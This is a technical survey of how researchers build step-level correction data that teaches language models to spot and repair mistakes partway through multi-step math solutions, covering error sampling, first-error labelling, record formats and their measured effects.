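# Building training data that teaches language models to notice and repair their own errors mid-solution

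## What this training data is and why it is made

Large language models solve mathematical and other multi-step problems by writing out their working, and an early mistake often carries through to the answer. Step-level correction data is meant to counter this. A builder takes a model's partial solutions, finds the first wrong step in each, writes a better continuation from that point and trains the model on the result. Most published measurements come from school and competition mathematics and from open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, so they are a weaker guide to larger models and to work where nobody can check the final answer against a known one.

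A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. In step-by-step reasoning, or chain-of-thought, the model writes intermediate results before the answer. A *step* is one unit of this writing, usually a sentence, line or paragraph, determined by a fixed splitting rule. A *prefix* is the problem together with the steps written so far, and a *continuation*, or rollout, is the text a model samples from a prefix, usually up to a final answer. Because sampling is random, one prefix yields many different continuations, and some may reach the right answer while others fail.

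Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to predict the tokens of given examples. Preference training uses *preference pairs*, which are two continuations of one prefix with one marked better, and raises the likelihood of the better one relative to the other. Outcome-reward reinforcement learning (RL) needs no written solutions. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker compares each final answer with the known one, and the update favours attempts that score above the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and every step in an attempt shares that score. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is crude, because the correct steps of a failed attempt lose probability along with the mistake, and when all eight attempts fail, the scores are all zero and the model learns nothing. On a set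 of Olympiad-level problems, the paper reports that more than 80% of the groups had no successful attempt at the start of training.

### How one error spreads

*S3C-MATH* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes a test problem about a puppy that eats one cup of food a day for its first 180 days and two cups a day after that. The question is how many 110-cup bags its owner needs in the first year. A model fine-tuned only on correct solutions calculated the second period as 2 × 365 = 730 cups, added the first 180, divided by 110 and answered nine bags. Its later steps followed correctly from the initial error. The same base model, after training on correction data, made the same error, wrote that it had made a mistake, recalculated the second period as 2 × (365 − 180) = 370 cups and reached the right answer, five. Its explanation of the mistake was muddled (it proposed a variable for the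 rest of the puppy's life), but the new calculation was correct.

The usual explanation for the first model's behaviour is that fine-tuning on correct solutions never shows a model a prefix with a mistake in it. At test time, the model continues from its own writing, and if that contains a wrong step, the fine-tuning examples have taught it only to carry on in the same style. The model had surely seen some corrections before fine-tuning, in its original training text.

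Roboticists met this problem earlier in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. In the worst case, it makes T²ε mistakes over T steps rather than about Tε, because its first mistake can put it in situations absent from the recordings, where it may err at every remaining step. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, that is 4 mistakes instead of 0.2. Some constructed problems reach this bound, but it doesn't predict how many mistakes a written solution will contain.

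Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then acts for itself. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes. The learner retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. Mistakes then grow roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to that total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The gain therefore depends on whether recovery is quick. Written mathematics looks like a favourable case because a writer can withdraw a bad line in the next one, but an agent that has deleted a file may be unable to restore it.

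Step-level correction data applies the idea behind DAgger in a simpler form. The situations are partial solutions that a model has written, and the "expert" is a person, a stronger model, or the same model given a *reference solution* (one known to be correct). Builders usually label only the first wrong step, and many run the process once, whereas DAgger repeats it.

*Reflective Recovery* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how much the missing experience of errors matters in practice. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in two ways. One version trained on its own correct solutions. For the other, they cut failed attempts at the midpoint, sampled five new continuations from each cut, and kept those that reached the right answer. With 6,000 examples each, the first version scored 34.7% and the second 37.5% on AIME 2025, an American competition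 exam, against 30.0% before training. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 2.8-point gap is less than one problem on average. The first version's score later fell from 35.3% to 30.0% as its data grew from 8,000 to 10,000 correct solutions. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to the absence of error states, which is plausible but goes beyond what the comparison can establish. They did not check that an error came before each cut, and the second version's examples come only from problems the model had failed at least once, so the two data sets probably differ in difficulty as well.

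### Correcting during a solution or after it

Much of the literature on "self-correction" studies how models revise a finished answer, rather than how they repair errors mid-solution. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), the model wrote a full solution, was told that there might be an error, and then wrote the solution again. Without special training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second on MATH, a set of competition problems, because it corrected its answers to 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

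A model that corrects an error mid-solution needs no second turn or prompt. It avoids generating both the text that would have followed from the error and a second full solution. The text avoided after the error can be long in extended reasoning. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that failed attempts run 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones on average.

The evidence for a gain in accuracy is weaker. Yan and colleagues trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mid-solution correction data and another on the same amount of whole-answer correction data. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the mid-solution version scored 81.65% and the whole-answer version 79.98%. On MATH, their scores were nearly equal, at 32.32% and 32.22%. A check at the end is still useful for errors that become apparent only when the answer is absurd.

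### Four stages and two kinds of record

The work has four stages. A builder *samples* full or partial solutions until some of them go wrong, then *locates* the first wrong step in each. The builder then *branches* from the steps before the error, where a person or model writes a corrected step and usually continues to a final answer that can be checked. Finally, the builder *trains* a model on this data. Yang and colleagues argue for concentrating on the first error because an attempt cannot succeed until that error is fixed, and because later errors often result from it, so correcting them may be wasted effort.

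One branch can yield two different training examples. In the puppy problem, a **repair record** would contain the correct first step, then the wrong line "2 × 365 = 730 cups", then a remark that the 365 days include the first 180, then "2 × 185 = 370 cups" and the rest of the solution. A **replacement record** would go directly from the correct first step to "2 × 185 = 370 cups", with no sign of the error.

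The repair record trains a model to flag and fix a mistake in the prefix it is given. Training on the whole text would also teach the model to write the wrong step, so Yan and colleagues apply a *loss mask*, which leaves that step in the context but does not train the model to produce it. The replacement record trains the model to avoid the mistake. In the version used by Yang and colleagues, the model trains on its own prefix followed by a single corrected step, which makes that step more likely where the error used to occur. The record contains no example of what to do after an error.

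The difference matters because no training prevents every mistake. *PivotOPD* (2026), which presents a training method for agents that work through tasks over many turns, tested the difference directly by replaying 72 decisive mistakes in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and letting the trained models continue from there. Training that included recovery raised the recovery rate by 26.9% over training aimed only at prevention. This is a small test in one environment, but it agrees with what the two records contain.

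Some data falls between the two. In Chen and colleagues' examples, the prefix may contain an error and the loss covers only the continuation, but the continuation need not mention the error. The same branch can also supply a preference pair. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), the prefix ends in a wrong step, the preferred text corrects it, and the rejected text is the step that would follow if the error went unnoticed.

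### From GPT-4's corrections to preparation for RL

An early and influential version is LeMa, from *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023). An and colleagues collected wrong solutions from several models, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4. They then gave GPT-4 each wrong solution, along with four worked examples of correction, and asked it to name the wrong step, explain the mistake and rewrite the solution from there. They kept the corrections that ended in the right answer, which came to 12,523 for GSM8K, 6,306 for MATH and 7,241 for a set of commonsense questions. They had first read 50 corrections by hand and judged 35 excellent and 11 good. In the other 4, GPT-4 had missed the wrong step or explained it unreasonably.

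Adding these corrections to ordinary solutions raised LLaMA-2-70B from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 23.6% to 25.0% on MATH. More text alone does not seem to explain the gains. When An and colleagues gave the comparison model extra correct solutions to match the number of training tokens, it reached 82.1% on GSM8K. When they matched the number of examples, corrections still improved four of the five models they tried, all but the smallest, LLaMA-2-7B. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, so gaps of one or two points are hard to interpret.

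Each LeMa record gives a complete wrong solution as input and its correction as output, so correction is a separate exercise from solving. At test time, An and colleagues asked only for solutions, not corrections. The model's first attempts improved, but LeMa did not show that a model can repair its own work.

In 2024, researchers began putting corrections inside the solution. Yan and colleagues built 532,000 repair records by inserting sampled wrong steps into existing correct solutions, and training on them raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on MATH from 30.6% to 33.1%. *Embedding Self-Correction as an Inherent Ability in Large Language Models* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to correct a whole attempt rather than a single step. The model writes a program, runs it, compares both the program and its output with the question, and revises if they disagree.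 GPT-4 wrote the first 37,000 examples, and a model trained on those produced the next batch.

Then RL produced the behaviour with no correction data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that skipped SFT and was trained with rewards for a correct final answer and the required format. During training, the model began to reflect and re-check its work, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 15.6% to 77.9%. Other evidence suggested that SFT on reflective solutions does little to improve self-correction. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) cites measurements by Kang and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on solutions with varying amounts of reflection. Models trained on the most reflective data scored 4.05 points higher in accuracy than those trained on the least, but 3.75 of those points came from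 better first answers and only 0.3 from reflection.

So the strong claim that models learn to correct themselves by being fine-tuned on this data looks hard to sustain. By 2026 the data's main use in reasoning research was a more modest one, preparing models for RL. RL can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally, and a round of SFT beforehand can make useful behaviour common enough to reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that the published recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 both put SFT before RL, and that DeepSeek repeats the two steps. Yang and colleagues use about 1,000 replacement records as a starting point for RL. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) describes a preparatory phase of 45,000 examples that teaches a model, among other things, to analyse its errors and write corrections. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) also puts SFT before RL,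 for models that reason about images.

Developers disclose less about the contents of their SFT data than about the order of training stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples before RL, but it describes them as conversational in style, and the faults it wanted to fix in R1-Zero were poor readability and language mixing. The pipeline overview in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes fine-tuning specialist models and then training them with RL, but doesn't mention step corrections.

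Reports on agents give more detail. For the agent portion of its data, *Motif 3* (2026) used a preliminary model to find failure-prone decisions in unsuccessful runs, generated related cases, and added corrected actions or continuations to the SFT mixture. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi's SeerRay Team, describes both kinds of record for a model that operates phone apps. Annotators replay a failed run, mark the first key error and supply the right action, which becomes the training target at that step. The wrong action also stays in the history, so that recovery can start from the state it caused. In separate runs, a stronger model takes over for a few steps when the student goes off course. The team gives the same reason as Ross and colleagues, that recordings of success teach a model how to proceed while it is on track but very little about how to get back. The team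 trains the model on this material with SFT, then runs two stages of RL. *ReTerm* (2026) uses a similar method for terminal agents, with roughly 10,000 recoveries that a stronger model wrote from the student's own failures.

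## Sampling partial solutions and obtaining wrong steps

A builder must first choose a source of wrong steps. The builder can have the model to be trained (the student) attempt whole problems, then keep the failed attempts. A model can also continue correct partial solutions one step at a time until some of the new steps are wrong. Planting mistakes in correct solutions, with a program or another model, takes the fewest resources.

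Full attempts match the student best because the student wrote both the prefix and the error. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) ran a model on problems with known answers and kept the solutions whose final answer was wrong. Yang and colleagues do the same with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the corrections in *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* also start from the model's own faulty prefix. However, a wrong final answer doesn't show which step was wrong. In the failed attempts that Yang and colleagues examined, more than 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step, so there is often a lot of correct reasoning to search through.

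If a single step sampled from a correct prefix is wrong, it must be the first wrong step, so there is no need to search for it. But the correct prefixes are often not the student's own writing. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, took solutions in which the model had reached the right answer, cut each at a random step, let the model continue at a raised temperature and kept the continuations that ended in a wrong answer. The prefixes this produces are the model's own and nearly always correct. When Lu and colleagues checked 87 right-answer solutions, only 2 of the 369 steps contained errors. The mistake lies somewhere after the cut, though not always in the next step, and the method works only on problems that the model can sometimes solve.

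A builder who plants errors knows where every mistake is and needs no samples from the student. But the student may make different mistakes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that models trained on planted arithmetic and Sudoku errors corrected far fewer of the errors that models make by themselves than of the planted ones.

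### Sampling the next step from a correct solution

The 532,000 repair records of Yan and colleagues are the largest example of single-step sampling. They started from MetaMathQA, a public set of 395,000 worked solutions. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) describes the whole set as derived from the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. It has 155,000 extra solutions to the original questions, 130,000 solutions to rephrased questions, and 110,000 solutions to reversed questions, which give the answer and ask for one of the original numbers.

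The procedure was as follows:

1. Divide the 395,000 solutions into five equal parts.
2. Fine-tune Llama-3-8B on four of them.
3. Take each solution in the fifth part, show the model the problem and the first step, and sample several candidates for the second step at a high temperature. Then show it the first two steps and sample candidates for the third, and so on.
4. Keep the candidates that are wrong. (Yan and colleagues counted a candidate as wrong if none of 16 continuations from it reached the right answer.)
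5. Repeat until each part has had its turn as the fifth.

The split holds out a fifth of the data so that the model is asked to continue only solutions it has not trained on. Given the opening of a solution it has trained on, a model tends to write the memorised next step, even at a high temperature, and so produces few errors and little variety.

However, this separation is weaker than it looks. GSM8K and MATH have about 7,500 training questions each, so MetaMathQA has on average about 26 solutions per original question. *MetaMath* (2023), which introduced the dataset, gives an example in which a man buys 4-pound packs of beef at $5.50 a pound and pays $110. One variant states the payment and asks how many packs he bought. Another keeps the original question about the payment, adds that the answer is 110, and asks for the number of packs. If Yan and colleagues divided the solutions at random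 (they say only that they divided them evenly), almost every held-out problem had variants of the same question in the training parts. Keeping all variants of a question in the same part would fix this, and it is easy to do because MetaMathQA lists the original question beside each solution.

As Yan and colleagues describe it, sampling begins with the second step, so no record has its error in the first. This is also a gap, because a model that misreads the question may well go wrong in the first step.

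### Reference prefixes and borrowed errors

Two mismatches in this design matter more. The first is that the prefixes are reference text rather than the student's own writing, which *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls "occupancy mismatch". The difference can be large. Yang and colleagues compared the probability of several kinds of training text under their base model, and reference solutions written by people or by Gemini were the least probable.

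The mismatch is probably smaller for Yan and colleagues. Their final training mixture also includes the original 395,000 solutions, so the student learns to write in the style of the prefixes. In the puppy problem, the models trained with and without correction data wrote almost the same first two steps.

Yan and colleagues also tried replacing the reference paths with new correct and incorrect steps for the same questions, generated by a tree search that explores many alternative continuations. The model trained on a correction set of equal size built from these steps scored 30.96% on MATH, compared with 32.32% for the version built on existing solutions and 30.58% with no corrections. Reference prefixes therefore seem to do little harm when the student also trains on the reference solutions, though this is less reassuring for a model that naturally reasons in a long, exploratory way.

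The second mismatch is that one 8-billion-parameter model supplied the errors for six different students. The table gives each student's accuracy after training on MetaMathQA alone and after adding the correction data.

| Student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 81.12 → 82.94 | 30.58 → 33.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.46 → 75.51 | 24.04 → 25.48 |
| DeepSeekMath | 79.30 → 82.49 | 38.22 → 41.40 |
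| Llama-3-70B | 88.55 → 91.66 | 45.70 → 46.22 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 84.08 → 84.76 | 51.32 → 51.76 |
| Qwen2-Math-72B | 88.86 → 88.93 | 54.66 → 55.12 |

Data built from one model's errors can still help another model. DeepSeekMath gained more than Llama-3-8B, the model that had made the errors. But the three students that were already strongest on MATH gained only about half a point on it. Perhaps they rarely make the errors of a weaker model, or perhaps these benchmarks leave them less to gain from any data of this kind. Sampling new errors from one of the Qwen models would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Yan and colleagues did not do this.

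*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* also takes its errors from an existing dataset. It builds correction pairs from the 10,000 examples that Lai and colleagues published in 2024 and uses them to train seven models. Qwen3-8B is newer than the data, so none of the errors can be its own. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 63.9% to 64.5%, while the older Qwen2-7B-Instruct went from 50.2% to 53.0%. The source of the errors might explain why recent models gain little, though the paper suggests another reason, that these models already correct themselves more often before training.

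Some evidence suggests that models err in similar ways. *LEMMA* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is distinct from the earlier LeMa, used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes of four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MATH. Misread questions, misapplied formulas and calculation errors were the most common types, in fairly similar proportions for all four. But these categories are broad, so two models can both be prone to calculation errors and still make them in different places.

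### Planted errors

*Internalized Self-Correction for Large Language Models* (Upadhyaya and Sridharamurthy, 2024) describes the method that takes the least effort. It replaces about 15% of the sentences in a text with wrong ones, each followed by a tag marking the mistake, a short reason and the correct sentence. In one training example, about a rectangle 7 cm long, the wrong sentence substitutes a length of 6 cm, the tag and reason identify the wrong substitution, and the next sentence uses 7 cm. At a rate of 15%, a ten-sentence solution contains one or two errors on average.

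Upadhyaya and Sridharamurthy offer one worked example as evidence and report no benchmark scores. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with and without the planted errors, then asked both versions to convert three hours into seconds, starting from a partial solution that used 50 minutes per hour. The version trained on planted errors flagged the conversion factor and reached 10,800 seconds, while the other answered 9,000. Because the researchers supplied the error themselves, the example doesn't show whether the model would notice a mistake of its own. They acknowledge that wrong sentences can be too simple or unrepresentative to be useful.

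*PORT* (2024) uses two other easy methods: corrupting digits in correct steps and having a weaker language model write wrong ones. It puts the wrong steps in preference pairs, which train the model only to avoid them, and reports better reasoning in Falcon2-11B and Mistral-7B. Preference pairs demand less of the wrong steps than repair records do, because a repair record has to teach the model what its own mistakes look like.

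Pan and colleagues make planted errors more realistic. They estimate which types of mistake are likely on each question, then have GPT-4o write a wrong solution containing a mistake of a chosen type. They combine these with errors sampled from the student, Llama-3-8B. Training on the mixture of about 89,000 records gave 38.3% on MATH, compared with 32.1% for a set of matching size built only from the student's own errors.

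This result counts against the view that a student's own errors are always the best material. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to diversity, since a model sampled at a moderate temperature repeats itself. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o also wrote the correct steps before each planted error, so the mixture contains more of a stronger model's reasoning. The comparison also measures overall accuracy, whereas Wu and colleagues' warning is about whether the model fixes the errors it makes. Planted errors could plausibly improve accuracy but do little for correction. It seems sensible to mix planted errors with the student's own, including enough of the student's own to test separately whether the model recognizes them.

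### How to split text into steps

Which step is the first wrong one depends on what counts as a step, and *TRACES* (2026) finds no agreed definition in the literature. The simplest rule is to split at line breaks, as Yang and colleagues do, or at blank lines. Lai and colleagues get clean boundaries by starting the model's answer with "Step 1:", and the model then numbers the remaining steps itself.

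Blank lines are often poor places to divide a solution into steps. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, show a solution in which "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" becomes one step and the equation it introduces becomes the next. The first step can't be judged right or wrong. Xiong and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model divide correct solutions into units that each have a single purpose, then fine-tuned smaller models to mark such units as they write. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0, while accuracy on a set of MATH problems barely changed (44.2% before, 44.7% after).

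Labelling takes more compute when solutions have more steps. Even with the longer units, Xiong and colleagues needed about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs to label every step in solutions to 40,000 problems, using their 7-billion-parameter model and 16 continuations per step. The problem is far worse for models that reason at length, because their output often splits into more than 150 steps of only about 30 tokens each.

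Other rules ignore the layout or use it only in part. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, start a new step where the model has low confidence in the next word, arguing that fixed markers seldom coincide with real decisions. *Believe Your Model* (2026) splits by paragraph because splitting at uncertain tokens produced steps that were too short. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) groups a roughly fixed number of tokens and extends each group to the next line break. These rules serve other purposes (training step judges, checking confidence during generation, shortening solutions), so they offer only rough guidance on correction data.

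Changing the rule for splitting a solution into steps also changes where the first wrong step falls. Suppose the model had written the faulty part of the puppy problem on three lines: "Next comes the rest of the year", "That is 365 days at two cups a day" and "2 × 365 = 730 cups". If steps are split at line breaks, the first wrong step is the second line, and the third is correct arithmetic on a wrong premise. If they are split at paragraphs, all three lines form one wrong step, and the correction has to rewrite the harmless first line as well. Shorter steps in a repair record also train the model to interrupt itself sooner, and very short ones may train it to object before it has written anything clearly wrong.

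For the same reason, step numbers from different papers aren't comparable. For example, the finding that most first errors come after step 50 applies to steps that end at line breaks. A builder who stores the error's position in characters can change the splitting rule later without losing that position.

### Temperature, number of samples and duplicates

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The model gives each possible next token a score *z*, and the sampler picks a token with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose the right digit has a 95% chance at *T* = 1 and one wrong digit has a 5% chance. The wrong digit's chance falls to about 1.5% at *T* = 0.7 and rises to about 11% at *T* = 1.4. A higher temperature therefore yields more errors per sample, but it also makes senseless tokens more likely, since a real vocabulary has many thousands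 of tokens rather than two.

Pan and colleagues found that raising the temperature of Llama-3-8B produced nonsensical errors that were generally absent when the model always took its most likely token, so they sampled at 0.7. Lu and colleagues wanted more errors but found that a constant high temperature could end in garbled strings. They made garbling less frequent by starting at 1.1 and adding 0.05 with each new step, up to a limit of 1.4. The lower setting looks safer for repair records, because garbled examples would teach a model to flag text it would hardly ever write.

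At a low temperature, it takes more samples to find an error. If a model goes wrong at a particular step 5% of the time, 8 samples have a 34% chance of including an error, 16 have 56% and 32 have 81%. Yan and colleagues do not report how many candidates they drew per prefix. With 8, a six-step solution would give 40 candidates, and checking each with 16 continuations would take 640 more samples for a single problem. Sampling full solutions also needs a limit. Lu and colleagues drew up to 100 per problem and stopped once they had one right and one wrong solution, which gave them pairs for about 6,500 of the 7,500 training questions in each of GSM8K and MATH.

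Many of the candidates will be the same mistake in different words. In the puppy problem, most wrong second steps might give 730 cups. Comparing the steps' results catches more of these duplicates than comparing their wording, and doing so before the correctness check avoids most of the checking work. However, removing every repeat gives the student's most frequent mistake the same weight as a one-off error. Keeping a few copies of each distinct error preserves some information about how often it occurs. Yan and colleagues describe no filter for duplicates, and they list more diverse wrong steps among their possible improvements.

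### Which problems to use

Xiong and colleagues needed both errors and correct continuations from the student, so they sampled 16 solutions per problem and dropped every problem on which all 16 were right or all 16 were wrong.

Within the remaining range, it seems better to give harder problems more records. Pan and colleagues tested a version that gives each problem up to 20 records in proportion to the student's failure rate, so a problem the student fails 30% of the time gets 6 and one it fails 90% of the time gets 18. With 90,700 records, only slightly more than before, accuracy on MATH rose from 38.3% to 44.8%.

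A harder mix of problems did not help by itself in a control experiment by Yan and colleagues. They suspected that their sampling had favoured difficult questions, so they repeated ordinary MetaMathQA solutions until the question mix matched that of their full training set. This barely changed the model's MATH score, from 30.58% to 30.92%, and lowered its GSM8K score from 81.12% to 78.54%. Pan and colleagues may have seen a different result because they generated new material for the hard problems, whereas this control only repeated old solutions.

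Yang and colleagues chose very hard problems because they wanted to prepare a model for RL on problems where it would otherwise receive no reward. From two collections of about 50,000 problems each, they kept only those that the model failed in all 64 attempts. For Omni-MATH, a set of 4,400 Olympiad-level problems, they required 128 failures. With a few hundred problems from a fourth source, this left about 4,500. They then kept only the problems where at least one of 32 continuations from the corrected step reached the right answer, which left 1,076.

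A model can fail a problem 64 times and still be able to solve it. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, it will fail 64 times in a row more than half the time. When Yang and colleagues sampled again on 334 of the Omni-MATH problems left unsolved after 128 attempts, the model solved 40 of them without any help. The filter also requires up to 7 million attempts, although stopping at the first success on each problem reduces that number considerably. And because the model has no correct solution of its own to most of these problems, the corrections depend heavily on reference solutions.

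Training on such problems can backfire. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a solution and a teacher model's next-token probabilities at every point are the training target. When they trained only on competition problems that the student currently failed, accuracy fell in all eight configurations they tried. Their explanation is that a teacher reading a flawed solution may continue it, so the student learns to follow its mistakes further. This is less likely to happen with the 1,076 records, because each stops at the corrected step.

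## Finding the first wrong step

Builders usually look only for the first wrong step, because later errors often follow from it. In the puppy problem, the 730 cups in the second step caused all the later wrong numbers. The division and rounding at the end are sound, so only the second step needs correcting.

Stopping at the first error also lets a builder avoid deciding which later steps count as wrong, a question on which researchers disagree. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that finds x = 2 where x should be 3, then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. Some researchers label every later step as wrong, as in *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). Others delete the later steps from their data, as in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). In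 *BioPRM* (2026), which covers biology laboratory protocols, an early error doesn't automatically make the later steps wrong.

Which step counts as the first error depends on how errors are defined. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) looked for the first step whose reasoning was incorrect, or that made the right answer unreachable unless the model revised it. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formally defines a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. This definition suits automatic labelling because a builder can test it by sampling, but it does not distinguish a repaired error from a correct step. A solution that states 730 cups, withdraws the figure and ends with five bags has the right answer, so the definition would count the 730 as a correct step.

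### Sampling continuations from each step

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, without paying people to label the steps. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate it, they had a 7-billion-parameter model continue the solution eight times from that step, then compared the final answers with the known one. The step's label is either the share of continuations that reach the right answer (a soft label), or 1 if any do and 0 if none do (a hard label).

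Yan and colleagues give each candidate step a hard label. They sample 16 continuations at a temperature of 1.0 and count the step as wrong only if all 16 fail. They chose this strict condition to avoid mistaking correct steps for wrong ones.

Whether this method works depends on how well the model can solve the problem. Suppose each continuation from a correct step reaches the right answer with probability *p*. The continuations are sampled independently, so all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. When that happens, the method labels the correct step "wrong". The table gives the probability of this error.

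| Success rate *p* | 8 continuations | 16 continuations | 64 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Keeping false alarms below 5% takes roughly 3/*p* continuations, where *p* is the model's chance of success on each one. Sixteen continuations are therefore plenty when the model succeeds 30% of the time, but a 10% success rate requires about 30 and a 5% rate about 60.

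Mislabelled steps are therefore concentrated in hard problems, and they can make up a larger share of the finished data than you might expect from the table. If 20 of 100 candidate steps are wrong and never lead to the right answer, then at *p* = 0.3 the rule flags those 20 and almost no correct steps. At *p* = 0.1, it also flags about 15 of the 80 correct steps, so 43% of the flagged steps are correct. At *p* = 0.05, it flags about 35 correct steps, so nearly two thirds of the flagged steps are correct.

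Each false alarm would become a repair record containing an apology for a correct step and an unnecessary correction. The next stage of Yan and colleagues' process is unlikely to catch these cases. They prompt a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to explain what went wrong, and the prompt states that the step contains an error, so the model has to make one up when the step is correct.

False alarms are a bigger problem when a builder labels a whole attempt rather than a single new step, because any correct step could be flagged by mistake. At *p* = 0.2, the chance is only 2.8% per step, but over 20 correct steps the chance of at least one false alarm is about 43%. A builder who scans from the start and stops at the first flagged step would stop too early in about 43% of such cases.

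The rule does not work on the hardest problems. Yang and colleagues tested it on Omni-MATH problems that their 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times. When the model continued from the steps before its first error, about 0.07% of the continuations succeeded. At that rate, all 16 continuations from a correct prefix would fail about 99% of the time, so the rule would flag almost every step.

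### Wrong steps that still reach the right answer

The opposite mistake is to label a wrong step as correct because one of its continuations succeeds. If each continuation succeeds with probability *r*, the rule misses the error with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^16, which is 28% at *r* = 0.02 and 56% at *r* = 0.05. With 64 continuations, the chance of a miss at *r* = 0.02 rises to 73%, so a builder who adds continuations to reduce false alarms also misses more real errors.

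This can happen when the model recovers from the error. If Yan and colleagues had labelled steps with their correction-trained model, which repaired its own error in the puppy problem, they would probably have counted the 730 as correct. They used a model trained only on ordinary solutions, which presumably recovered less often. But a builder who repeats the process with an improved model will find fewer and fewer of the errors that the model can already repair, and will have to look for examples among those it can't. The same applies to models that learned through RL to re-check their work.

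The other way is luck, when two mistakes cancel out or a bad argument happens to end at the right number. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with correct final answers, and the share that contained a wrong step was:

- 3.5% on GSM8K
- 18.8% on MATH
- 32.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems
- 51.8% on Omni-MATH

These solutions came from 2024 Qwen and Llama models, so newer models may have lower rates. Still, the steep rise suggests that continuations produce more misses as well as more false alarms on harder problems.

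A builder could require more than one successful continuation before accepting a step. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step and raised the required share of successes from 1/8 to 7/8. The models they trained on these labels got worse as the threshold rose. A high threshold marks correct but difficult steps as errors, which would explain the decline.

It may be better to compare the success rate after a step with the rate before it. A fall from 60% to 5% suggests an error even though some continuations still succeed. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for models that write software tests, with a fixed threshold of 0.5 where there is no earlier rate, such as at the first step. In a manual check of 450 labels, the researchers changed 46, or about 10%. That is a respectable result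 for automatic labels, but it doesn't show how well the rule would work on long mathematical solutions.

### Binary search

Labelling every step of a long attempt is expensive. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce the cost with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by repeatedly halving the solution:

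1. Start with an attempt whose final answer is wrong. Treat the problem alone as a sound prefix and the whole attempt as a faulty one.
2. Sample continuations from the midpoint between the longest prefix known to be sound and the shortest known to be faulty.
3. If any continuation reaches the right answer, treat the midpoint as sound. If none does, treat it as faulty.
4. Repeat until the sound and faulty prefixes differ by one step, which is the first wrong step.

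Suppose an attempt has 64 steps and goes wrong at step 41. A binary search samples continuations after steps 32, 48, 40, 44, 42 and 41. At 16 continuations per step tested, it needs 6 × 16 = 96 continuations, compared with 64 × 16 = 1,024 to label every step. In general, the number of continuations the search needs grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

Luo and colleagues used eight continuations per test and divided solutions into about 16 pieces by length, ignoring where sentences end. They argue that training a process reward model doesn't require neat boundaries. A repair record probably does need them, because it has to show a complete wrong step followed by a remark about it.

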